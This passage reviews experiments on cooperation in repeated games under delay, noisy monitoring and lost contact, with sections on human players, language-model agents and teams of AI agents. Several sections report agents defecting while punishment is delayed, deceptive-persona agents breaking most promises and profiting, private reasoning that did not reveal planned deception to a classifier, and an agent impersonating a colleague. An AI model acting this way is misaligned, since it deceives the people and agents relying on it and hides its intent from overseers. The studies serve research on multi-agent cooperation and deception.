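| 18 and 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea used payoffs of 18 and 4 and divided the minute into between 2 and 60 steps. With two or four steps, cooperation never got started. It then rose almost linearly as the delay before a player could respond got shorter, and with one-second steps it came close to the level players reached when they could respond at any moment.

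A defector with these payoffs gains 8 points per minute until the partner responds. With eight steps, the response takes an eighth of a minute, so the defector gains 1 point. When players could respond at any moment, they typically took about 0.6 seconds, so the defector gained only 0.08 points. A player who offered to cooperate also risked little, because they could quickly withdraw the offer if the partner ignored it.

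When players could respond at any moment, the typical pair cooperated from about the fifth second until the last few seconds. They did so despite knowing exactly when each game would end, which by the standard argument should lead to defection throughout. If one player broke off cooperation before the final ten seconds, the pair eventually resumed it in 85 percent of cases. People can therefore repair cooperation without talking if they see each other's moves clearly and can answer quickly.

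### Talking once or before every round

In many relationships, people see each other's actions only imperfectly. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, combined three kinds of monitoring with three amounts of talk. Their 458 participants each played seven repeated games, with a new partner each time. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average.

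After each round, a computer turned each player's choice into a signal that was wrong 10 percent of the time. A player's payoff depended on their own choice and on the signal about their partner's. With perfect monitoring, players saw both choices and both signals. With noisy public monitoring, they saw both signals but not the partner's choice. With noisy private monitoring, they saw only the signal about their partner, so they did not know what signal their partner had seen about them.

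Some pairs could not talk. Others had a two-minute chat before the first round, and a third group also had 40 seconds to chat before every later round. With perfect monitoring, people cooperated 26 percent of the time without chat, 79 percent with one chat and 90 percent with chat before every round, according to Anwar and Georgalos's calculations from the original data (*Playing Against the Machine*, 2026). Without chat, cooperation was about equally low under all three kinds of monitoring.

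The first chat helps because cooperating with an unknown partner is risky. Suppose the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. Allowing for wrong signals, the average payoffs per round were 35 for defecting against a cooperator, 27 for mutual cooperation, 19 for mutual defection and 3 for cooperating with a defector. Games lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds against a grim-trigger partner, grim trigger earns 5 × 27 = 135 and always defecting earns 35 + 4 × 19 = 111. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger earns 3 + 4 × 19 = 79 and always defecting earns 5 × 19 = 95. Under perfect monitoring, cooperation is therefore worth trying only if the chance of a grim-trigger partner is at least 40 percent. Dvorak and Fehrler calculate that noise raises this threshold to about 76 percent under public monitoring and 77 percent under private monitoring.

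In every condition with chat, at least 78 percent of choices in the first round were cooperative. What happened afterwards depended on the monitoring. Dvorak and Fehrler's 2018 working paper gives these changes in percentage points:

| | Perfect monitoring | Noisy public monitoring | Noisy private monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average cooperation from one chat | 53 | 39 | 44 |
| Fall over 11 rounds after one chat | 10 | 31 | 35 |
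| Fall over 11 rounds with chat before every round | 0 | 8 | Less than 1 |

Under noise, cooperation stayed stable only when people could talk before every round. The evidence for this is clear across all seven games but weaker in the last three, when players were experienced. In those three games, cooperation under noise fell by 36 points with a single chat and by 12 or 13 points with chat before every round, but the difference in the rate of decline was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Chat before every round also raised average cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring, though this benefit was clearly larger under noise only in the final game.

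Wrong signals gave players something to discuss. If two players always cooperate, at least one of the two signals in a round is wrong with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. The chance of at least one false sign of defection is 65 percent over five rounds and 90 percent over 11. So a pair that agreed to cooperate also needed to know what to do after a bad signal. Dvorak and Fehrler found that the first chat seldom dealt with this. People often proposed that both cooperate, but threats of punishment appeared in at most about 3 percent of their contributions.

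When they could talk again, 64 percent of people under private monitoring told their partner about the first bad signal. Some mentioned it directly, while others named a payoff that revealed it or expressed disappointment. Theories of noisy private observation rely on such reports.

People also became more forgiving when they could chat. Under public monitoring, players who had cooperated and then received a bad signal about their partner cooperated again 43 percent of the time without chat, 68 percent after one chat and 79 percent with chat before every round. Under private monitoring, the figures were 43, 59 and 73 percent. Repeated chat mattered even more when a player had defected and the partner seemed to have defected too. After one chat, only 14 percent of these players cooperated again under public monitoring and 7 percent under private monitoring. With chat before every round, 34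 and 37 percent did.

In theory, more talk could also weaken cooperation, because the threat of punishment no longer deters players who expect to talk their way out of it. Dvorak and Fehrler cite mixed results from earlier experiments. In a two-stage game, Andersson and Wengström (2012) found slightly less cooperation when players could talk again between the stages, but other researchers found that further talk helped. In Dvorak and Fehrler's own experiment, any such weakening was smaller than the benefit of talking again.

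### Clear evidence can lead to harsher punishment

Talking after a bad signal gives players information, but it may also make them more willing to forgive. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested whether better information would help without further talk. They analysed the choices of 136 people who chatted once before each game and then saw public signals that were wrong 20 percent of the time.

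For some participants, the two signals were independent. For the others, both players received the same signal whenever they had made the same choice, so different signals meant that one of them had defected. This resembles Awaya and Krishna's mechanism, in which players compare reports, except that the computer made every report honest. With the study's payoffs, players who relied on the public signals could sustain cooperation in equilibrium only if the chance of another round was at least 81 percent with independent signals, or 54 percent with matched ones. The actual chance was 80 percent, so theory predicted more cooperation with matched signals.

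The matched signals made no difference to average cooperation, which was 78 percent with them and 79 percent with independent signals. In the last three games, cooperation fell by 19 points over the first five rounds with matched signals and by 9 points with independent ones.

More than half the players with matched signals understood what a mismatch meant and based their strategy on it. Most of them played a version of grim trigger, defecting for good after the first mismatch. When players had cooperated and saw a good signal about themselves but a bad one about their partner, those with matched signals cooperated again only 33 percent of the time. Players with independent signals, for whom the bad signal could have been an error, did so 79 percent of the time.

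Better evidence did not keep cooperation stable, because people used it to punish without forgiving. Pairs almost never discussed mismatches in their chat, so few had agreed on a milder response. The study did not test whether more talk would have led pairs to agree on one. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025), in *Exchanging Private Information to Sustain Cooperation in Noisy, Indefinitely Repeated Interactions*, have also registered two treatments with private monitoring and matched signals, which could show more directly how much exchanging reports helps.

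### One chat with an AI partner

Anwar and Georgalos used Dvorak and Fehrler's payoffs and the same 80 percent chance of another round, but removed the errors, so players saw exactly what their partner had done. Their 234 participants played against the language model GPT-5.2 or against another person, and knew which. The AI started each game with no memory of earlier ones.

| AI partner | Rounds in which people cooperated | Games in which cooperation broke down | Breakdowns in which the person defected first |
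|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 49% | 64% | 99.6% |
| One chat before play | 84% | 27% | 81.5% |
| Chat before every round | 85% | 32% | 95% |

One chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round raised it by less than one point more. When people chatted before every round with a human partner, they cooperated 76 percent of the time, 8 points less than with the AI. That difference was just short of statistical significance, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

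The comparison between partners is imperfect because people had 120 seconds for each chat with the AI but only 40 with another person, and the two groups played at different universities. The no-chat sessions also took place at a different university from the other AI sessions, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect.

In every condition, the AI cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of its games. Without chat, people often took advantage of this, even though the AI punished almost every defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds.

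Anwar and Georgalos estimated which simple strategies best fitted people's choices. Without chat, always defecting and grim trigger each accounted for about 40 percent of players. After one chat, always defecting almost disappeared and grim trigger rose to 56 percent. With chat before every round, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation among people playing with the AI and tit-for-tat among people playing with another person, each at about 40 percent.

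These estimates do not show that people would have kept cooperating with an AI that cheated. Unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all lead to the same choices until someone defects. In the AI games with chat, only about 16 percent of rounds came after a defection and so could help distinguish the strategies.

In the same study, when players promised to cooperate if their partner did, they kept their word in 94 percent of cases after one chat and 98 percent with a chat before every round. Players who threatened to punish defection followed through in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner then defected.

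Anwar and Georgalos attribute this pattern to the human participants, but the counts combine statements by people and by the AI. With chat before every round, about 560 statements contained a threat, and going by the paper's percentages, people made only about 14 of them. People made only about 5 percent of the conditional promises after one chat, and 2 percent with chat before every round. The figures therefore mostly describe GPT-5.2, which kept its promises more reliably than it carried out its threats.

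### Why further chats added so little

The two studies' results seem to differ even under perfect monitoring. Chat before every round raised cooperation by 11 points over a single chat in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, but by less than one point with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further talk helped little because the AI started by cooperating and rarely defected first.

Cooperation still broke down in 27 percent of games after one chat and needed repair. Because observation was accurate, false signals could not have caused these breakdowns. Usually the person had chosen to defect, and an explanation from the AI would not have changed their reason.

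Accurate observation is therefore another possible explanation. Even with perfect monitoring, Dvorak and Fehrler's players were paid based on signals that were sometimes wrong, so a player with an honest partner could still get a bad result. The second study both removed this noise and replaced the human partner with an AI.

Dvorak and Fehrler used human partners throughout and changed only what players could see, so their results show that hiding a partner's choices makes cooperation decline faster after one chat. But neither study tested human pairs with a single chat and no noise, or an AI partner whose moves people saw imperfectly. It is therefore unclear whether further chats added nothing because observation was accurate or because the AI was a steady partner. People may also have expected the AI to behave differently, which Anwar and Georgalos did not ask about.

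By the end of the experiment, Dvorak and Fehrler's one-chat pairs with perfect monitoring had caught up with the pairs who talked before every round. One chat was therefore enough for people who could see each other's choices and had some experience, even without an unusually cooperative partner.

Broader evidence also suggests that one conversation is often enough. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis found no statistically significant difference between the effects of talking before play and talking throughout. But an average across many experiments can hide a benefit that appears mainly when players have to interpret unreliable signals. The results suggest using the first conversation to agree on cooperation and on a response to bad signals, then talking again when those signals are ambiguous. No experiment covered here tested a schedule between talking once and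 talking throughout, such as a chat every third round or only after a bad signal.

### What short games can say about long isolation

None of the experiments with chat isolated the players completely. Pairs that could chat only once still learned something about each other's conduct after every round. Friedman and Oprea hid moves, but never for longer than a minute. The experiments therefore apply better to robots that have lost their radios but can still see each other's tracks than to robots that have lost all contact.

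The formula for fixed gaps predicts how long players could go without seeing each other's moves and still cooperate. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, cooperation requires 0.8ᵏ to be at least (37−30)/(37−17) = 0.35, where k is the number of rounds between complete and accurate reports. Four rounds meet this condition (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), but five do not (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Researchers could test the prediction by hiding all moves and payoffs for four rounds in some games and five in others.

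The games were also short. The longest in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment lasted 13 rounds, and their figures for the decline in cooperation stop at round 11. Under noise, cooperation fell by about three points per round after a single chat, but the data do not show whether it would level off or drop to the rate of pairs who had never talked.

However, these experiments measure the gap between conversations in rounds rather than hours, so a robot that makes five decisions during a week of silence may have more in common with the players than one that makes thousands in an hour. The experiments can help estimate how many decisions an agreement will survive, at least when each decision has similar stakes and the agents get some feedback after it. They provide little evidence about the effect of time itself, because the players chose within minutes of their last conversation, the payoffs never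 changed, and neither partner had time to acquire new goals.

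## How language-model agents behave under delay and silence

Two programs that each take a second to decide can make many choices while a reply is on its way, so even a short delay can matter. Researchers have begun to test language models in games where the players' interests partly conflict and replies come late, or where the players cannot communicate at all.

### Exploiting a slow reply

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata had pairs of agents running on either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. The temptation, reward and punishment payoffs were 5, 3 and 1. Each agent chose once a second whether to cooperate or defect, but a change of action affected the payoffs and became visible to the partner only when it reached the server, after a fixed delay. The researchers tried delays from 0 to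 20 seconds, equal for both agents, and ran ten trials per condition. They told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, where one agent defects while the other cooperates, rose and then fell, and mutual defection hardly changed. Both models showed this pattern.

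Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall in cooperation to slower punishment. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that its partner had not retaliated, took this for patience, and defected. They attribute the recovery to how the agents retaliated, which was mostly something close to tit-for-tat, often with a return to cooperation soon after a defection. One defection set off a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation when the delay was moderate, but such chains were rarer when it was long.

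The payoffs alone would predict a steady decline. Suppose the agents earn their payoffs every second, know when the trial ends and play grim trigger. A defector then gains 2 points a second until its punishment takes effect, and loses 2 points a second from then on. Ignoring the time agents take to decide, this gives:

| Delay | Points gained before punishment | Defection pays if it takes effect after | Earliest answer to a punishment takes effect at |
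|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 | second 50 | second 15 |
| 10 seconds | 20 | second 40 | second 30 |
| 15 seconds | 30 | second 30 | second 45 |
| 20 seconds | 40 | second 20 | second 60 |

Cooperation recovered at a 20-second delay, although it should have been at its lowest because almost any defection pays at that delay. The researchers measured cooperation only in the last 20 seconds of each trial, and the trial ends before a defector can respond to being punished, so repeated retaliation has no time to develop. The recovery may therefore be partly due to the length of the trial, and might disappear in a longer game. The agents' limited memory may also have contributed. They saw only the last 15 seconds of changes, so with a 20-second delay, a punishment arrived after the defection that provoked it had dropped out of the record.

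To test their explanation, Nishimoto and colleagues built a simple model without a language model. An agent plays tit-for-tat with probability p. Otherwise, it defects with probability α times the delay. They set p at 0.8 or 0.9 and α at 0.1 or 0.2, ran 500 trials per point, and largely reproduced the fall and recovery.

With p = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the chance of defecting for reasons other than tit-for-tat is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent at a 5-second delay and 20 percent at 10 seconds, where it stops rising because α times the delay has reached 1. In the verbal explanation, the temptation to defect keeps growing at 15 and 20 seconds, but the model produces the recovery without this growth. The model shows only that delayed revenge could have caused the curve.

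With only ten trials per condition, chance could also have affected the results considerably. If the rate of mutual cooperation varied between trials with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 13 points. The initial fall is better supported than the recovery, because it was large and fits what Friedman and Oprea saw in people. The recovery was only partial, although it appeared in both models.

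A bigger worry is that every agent in the delay test was assigned the same personality: very agreeable, very neurotic and low in conscientiousness. Nishimoto and colleagues say the agents returned to cooperation quickly because they were agreeable, so less agreeable agents might produce a different curve.

One sentence in a prompt can change a model's strategy. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and after each possible outcome of the previous round. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after its partner had exploited it. When the researchers added "Maximize your own number of points", it almost always defected. The agents in the delay test had much the same goal and still cooperated a good deal, which suggests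 that the personality in their prompt mattered, though the two prompts also differed in other ways. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies personas, framing and memory format while keeping the game fixed, and the delay experiment needs the same checks.

### Waiting before punishing

In theory, cooperation can survive a known delay. Kinateder proves that the folk theorem still holds when every player sees the others' moves after a fixed delay, even if the delay differs from pair to pair. Fudenberg and colleagues show how this can work using threads, in which players respond to each move only once everyone must have received the report on it.

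*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) describes a similar rule for agents that learn by trial and error. Its "delayed grim" strategy ignores the latest round and cooperates only if both players cooperated in the round before it. Two learners have no reason to abandon this strategy if δ is above √((T−R)/(T−P)). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 0.71, the same as the minimum for threads with a delay of one round.

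The agents in the delay test had the information to play this way, since they knew the delay and saw the server's time stamps. An agent using threads would infer nothing from the absence of punishment during the delay, because no punishment could have arrived yet. The agent that took its partner's silence for patience made the mistake of treating that absence as evidence.

Some language models also depart from the theory by ignoring how long a game is likely to last. When Pal and colleagues raised the chance of the game ending after each round from 1 to 50 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did not change their strategies. That change lowers δ from 0.99 to 0.5 and cuts the longest gap between accurate logs that grim trigger can survive from 68 rounds to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did become less cooperative, as theory predicts, but their strategies were not equilibria.

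In games of exactly ten rounds, all the models except GPT-5 cooperated to the end, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. Defecting in the last round scores more whatever the partner does, so the other models gave up points. Agents like these might keep cooperating through a gap longer than the formulas allow, but a partner that does the calculation could exploit them. Newer models may be less cooperative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once.

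Unlike in the test, delays between real models are rarely equal. In *Four Bridges* (2026), where agents act whenever they are ready, GPT-5.6 Terra took a median of 2.4 seconds per turn and Grok 4.6 took 8.7. The faster model had a median of 13 turns per run, and the slower one had 4. Still, slower models did not do clearly worse when they held the information the others lacked. Nobody seems to have tested whether a fast agent learns to exploit a slow one in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

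### Falling out of step

Agents can also stop cooperating when they see every move on time but cannot explain their own. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had agents running Gemma-3-12B play 30-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A random error flipped 10 percent of their actions, so a defection could be an accident. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In the games with messages, each agent could write one sentence per round after choosing its action, and its partner read it before the next choice.

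In one silent game, two agents with neutral instructions cooperated until round 6, when the first agent defected to see how the second would react. The second retaliated, but by then the first had gone back to cooperating. The first then retaliated just as the second went back to cooperating, and they continued this way, each punishing the other for a defection that had already ended. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

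In a repeated game that allowed messages, two language-model agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this time but hoped they could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly continued to cooperate after that.

Across the games, the probability that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 without messages to 0.22 with them. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.05 to 0.14 and 0.18 to 0.27, do not overlap. The rates are still low, and an agent that returns alone gets exploited. If the two agents decided independently, the probability that both would return in the same round would be 0.8 percent without messages and 4.8 percent, or about once in 21 rounds, with them. Messages can raise that chance by getting both agents to return together, as in round 18.

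The agents played a much longer game than their instructions implied. The instructions gave each round a 70 percent chance of leading to another, so the average game would last just over three rounds, and only about one in 30,000 would reach round 30. The short expected length may have made the agents less willing to put effort into repair, although their strategies may not have depended on the stated probability, as with some of the models that Pal and colleagues tested.

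Agents can restore cooperation without exchanging messages if a conciliatory move is clear enough. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes two firms that choose how much to produce and do best jointly when each produces 3.75 units. When the researchers made one firm produce 5.625 units, the agent running the other raised its output to 5. When they cut the first firm's output to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75. This was a single demonstration without noise. If one action in ten is accidental, a partner cannot be sure that a conciliatory move was intended.

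### Messages as cover

The same channel helped agents that were willing to lie. Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave some agents a deceptive persona, using a prompt that described them as self-interested and allowed them to consider misleading their opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1 percent and benevolent agents broke none.

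Lying did not earn high payoffs there, because a cheated partner could stop cooperating. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. Without messages, a population of deceivers was stable in 26 percent of the resampled simulations, but with messages, benevolent agents usually took over and the deceivers died out.

The result was different in a public-goods game, where four agents share a supply of apples. Each round, an agent either harvests for itself or cleans up waste for everyone. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners hold it steady. If too much waste builds up, the apples stop growing. The table gives average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three others of the same type.

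| Group | Channel | Deceiver | Each of the others | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent agents | Silent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Three benevolent agents | Messages | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Three neutral agents | Silent | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Three neutral agents | Messages | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

Among benevolent agents, the deceiver's share of the group's payoff rose from 37 to 63 percent. Deceivers promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested, and the others cleaned more than they had in silence. The group's total payoff also rose, so anyone who looked only at the total would have judged the channel a success.

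The others could see who had harvested, but they had no way to punish one agent alone, because an agent that stops cleaning harms the whole group. Messages did protect benevolent agents from a merely neutral newcomer, cutting its payoff from 4.03 to 1.50. But in groups that mixed only neutral and benevolent agents, talking slightly lowered the group's total, because the agents cleaned more than necessary and left apples unpicked.

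A classifier trained on the wording of the deceivers' private reasoning did no better than chance at predicting which promises they meant to break, so reading that reasoning would not have exposed them. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations perfectly separated deliberately broken promises from those broken by error, but it had only 25 examples in which the agent had meant to cooperate and an error intervened.

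Larger models can act against their own announcements even without being given a deceptive persona. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents write a private plan, announce an action and then act, for ten rounds. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. The share of broken announcements ranged from zero to 98.6 percent, and the same model could keep to its announcements in one game and break them in another. Where the share was highest, more than 90 percent of the deviations were already in the private plans.

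Agents sometimes broke fewer announcements after repeated contact. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6 percent in the second and between 12 and 28 percent after that. In a game where one player has to volunteer for the rest, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 percent to more than 30. Breaking an announcement could also help. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal but nearly always ordered the cheap one, which was better for everybody.

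Groups that mixed models had a further problem because some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Agents may also deceive each other when they share a goal. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi and colleagues classed 28.65 percent of messages between GPT-5.4 agents with fully aligned goals as deceptive, compared with 21.65 percent between competitors, although the prompts did not mention deception.

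### Does talk make conduct steadier?

An agent that has lost contact with its partner has to guess what the partner is doing, which is easier if the partner rarely changes course. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured how often agents changed their action from one round to the next. They tested four small open models on four games, each presented in six ways, such as a business deal or a social occasion. For each of the 96 combinations, 100 pairs played ten rounds with a one-sentence message from each agent before every round, and another 100 pairs played without messages.

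On average, agents changed their action in 63.8 percent of possible cases without messages and 18.9 percent with them. Messages made conduct significantly steadier in 71 combinations and less steady in five. The other 20 showed no clear effect. These are the rates of change in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% |
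| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% |

Steadier conduct could simply have meant steady defection, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 59 to 82 percent.

All five reversals involved Gemma or Falcon in games presented as social or team situations, and none was in the prisoner's dilemma. Four were in games where the players' interests conflict less, including Harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Lorè and colleagues do not establish why messages made the agents' behavior less stable there.

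The very high rates in silence look odd. Most Qwen and Granite agents changed their action after every round, even in Harmony, where they had nothing to gain by it. Most pairs that alternated perfectly in Harmony did so in step, both cooperating and then both defecting. Two tit-for-tat players cannot fall into that pattern, so it differs from the mistimed retaliation in the Gemma games. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating the last letter they wrote. If so, part of the improvement comes from breaking that habit rather than from building trust.

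A further test supports this suspicion for some of the models. The researchers took decisions from games with messages, kept the history fixed and changed only the latest text. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of change by 13 percentage points compared with no text, and unrelated sentences about the sky and grass lowered it by 7 points. For Falcon, the unrelated sentences worked as well as the message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message did not help, so Granite's large overall improvement probably came from earlier messages and the history they had created.

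The kind of channel also affects cooperation. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), average cooperation in groups of agents rose from 59 percent in silence to 92 percent when everyone could read the messages. With private messages only, the average was 70 percent, and Gemini's cooperation fell from 55.5 percent in silence to 31.5 percent. In the repeated games of *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), messages in ordinary language reduced Mistral Large's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

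Agents that have to divide resources among themselves may need more than the single exchange that was enough for most people playing with an AI. *DPBench* (2026) has five agents reach for shared forks at the same moment, and they deadlock if each takes one and waits for another. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90 percent of runs without messages, and one round of messages did not eliminate the deadlocks. With three rounds of messages before each move, they never deadlocked in 20 runs.

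### Cutting the link and restoring it

Lorè and colleagues tested agents with messages before every round or with no messages at all, so their results do not show whether agents keep acting consistently after messages stop. If Qwen still changed its action 13.1 percent of the time after messages stopped, and each round were independent, it would repeat its last action for five rounds about half the time. If the rate went back to 85.2 percent, its partner would do better to expect a change every round.

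No published experiment appears to have cut contact between language-model agents partway through a mixed-motive game and later restored it. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents harvested apples from trees that die if stripped bare, while a greedy program kept picking and sudden losses removed more of the fruit. Talking helped people only a little. As the losses grew, the GPT-4 groups did much worse without communication than with it, and even with it they did not match people. But the disturbances affected only the apples, and each group could communicate either throughout the game or not at all.

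*MELD* (2026) cut a real network link between stores of knowledge that agents share, then repaired it. The stores diverged while the link was down. After the repair, they matched again on the status of every claim, whatever order the updates arrived in. The experiment tests the merging of records described earlier, and it gives agents no incentive to cheat.

The test of the fixed-gap formula suggested earlier for people would also work for language models, with messages hidden as well as moves and payoffs until a full log appears. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 90 percent chance of another round, cooperation should survive gaps of up to six rounds but not seven. Several models ignore the chance that a game will end, so their behavior may not change when the gap reaches seven rounds. If the agents could describe their conduct before the log appears, the test would also show whether they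 use the first message after a silence to admit a defection or to hide it.

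## What this means for teams of AI systems at work

Agents that work for the same owner have no defection to hide, but their messages can still be lost, late or incomplete. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced such faults into teams of language-model agents. Its 29,000 runs covered 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work, with three models and three ways of arranging the team. In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached their target, and 80.2 percent of the runs with these faults failed.

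### When messages fail

Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When a worker's results never arrived or missed a deadline, the failure was always visible, because another agent was waiting for them. When only part of a message arrived, 76.2 percent of the failures were silent. In one run, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the agent responsible for checking it accepted it. The team's final answer was still correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the evidence was missing, so their failure rates include some runs that produced correct answers.

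In the sequential teams, a worker passed its results to a verifier, which passed them to the agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchical teams, a supervisor assigned the work and checked the results. Under faults, the sequential teams succeeded in 3.3 percent of runs and the hierarchical teams in 3.2 percent, compared with 53.0 percent for "flat" teams. The flat teams were sequential teams in which the worker also sent its results directly to the deciding agent, by a route the faults did not affect. The gap of 50 points therefore mostly measures the benefit of a spare copy, not of working without a supervisor. When the worker's results went missing on the main route, the spare route raised success by about 66 points. When the original request to the worker went missing, the spare route made almost no difference because the worker had no results to send.

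A team can also recover if it fetches the lost information again. In 110 website administration runs without a spare route, the fault removed a result that the worker had requested. The worker later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which it did not receive another table failed. Using a better model rescued at most 4.5 percent of failed runs, while switching to the flat arrangement rescued between 19 and 27 percent.

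Zhou and colleagues then tested two repairs on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 68 percent of the failures. Checking that the evidence was complete, and fetching it again if not, rescued the rest. The second repair needs a clean source to fetch from. In sequential teams, it rescued all 18 runs when the fault hit only the first delivery, but none when the fault also hit the replacement.

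Agents can have evidence of an error and still not act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the agents had produced or received evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A limit on waiting, followed by a check of the recipient's name, might have saved the run.

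### Vehicles and drones on unreliable radio

A message between moving agents can arrive intact but too late. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that relies on a nearby vehicle to report a pedestrian it cannot see. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 14 metres for each second of delay. It therefore needs a default that is safe without the message, such as slowing at blind corners.

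Radio capacity is limited, so the team must also decide which messages to send first. Hu and colleagues propose comparing runs of the same task in which a message is delivered, delayed or withheld, and giving priority to the messages that change the result most. A message's similarity to information the receiver already has is a poor guide to its priority, because a message that is mostly repetition may still contain the one fact the receiver lacks.

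When a drone in a search team loses its link, the others may need to take over its area, but they cannot tell whether it has crashed or is still searching. They could agree before take-off that a drone's claim to an area expires after 15 minutes without contact. A disconnected drone that is still flying can then tell from its own clock when the others will move in, and can head back into radio range. Shortening the limit reduces the time a crashed drone's area goes unsearched, but increases duplicated searching.

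### Teams that share a forum or repository

Software agents can leave messages in a shared place and read them later, so they do not need to be in contact at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

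The team, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million. However, about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The team's advantage may have come largely from its freedom to choose where to look. Together, the two methods found 275 different flaws, with only 12 found by both.

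Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave agent teams of different sizes six hours to rebuild large programs without seeing the source code. No agent was in charge. Each one announced the part it was taking, then posted the facts it had confirmed and the approaches that had failed, so that others would not repeat them. When an agent reconnected after losing its connection, the system fetched the messages it had missed. The system also numbered every event so that no agent handled one twice.

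Averaged over five programs, a single agent passed 19.3 percent of the tests and 128 agents passed 28.8 percent. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, the pass rate was 34 percent with one agent and 51 percent with 128, but only 55 percent with 1,024. The researchers did not run equally large teams without the shared notes, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from sharing and how much from extra labour.

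Agents find it harder to work together when their work depends on each other's. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game, and all the games were bad. Teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged their work.

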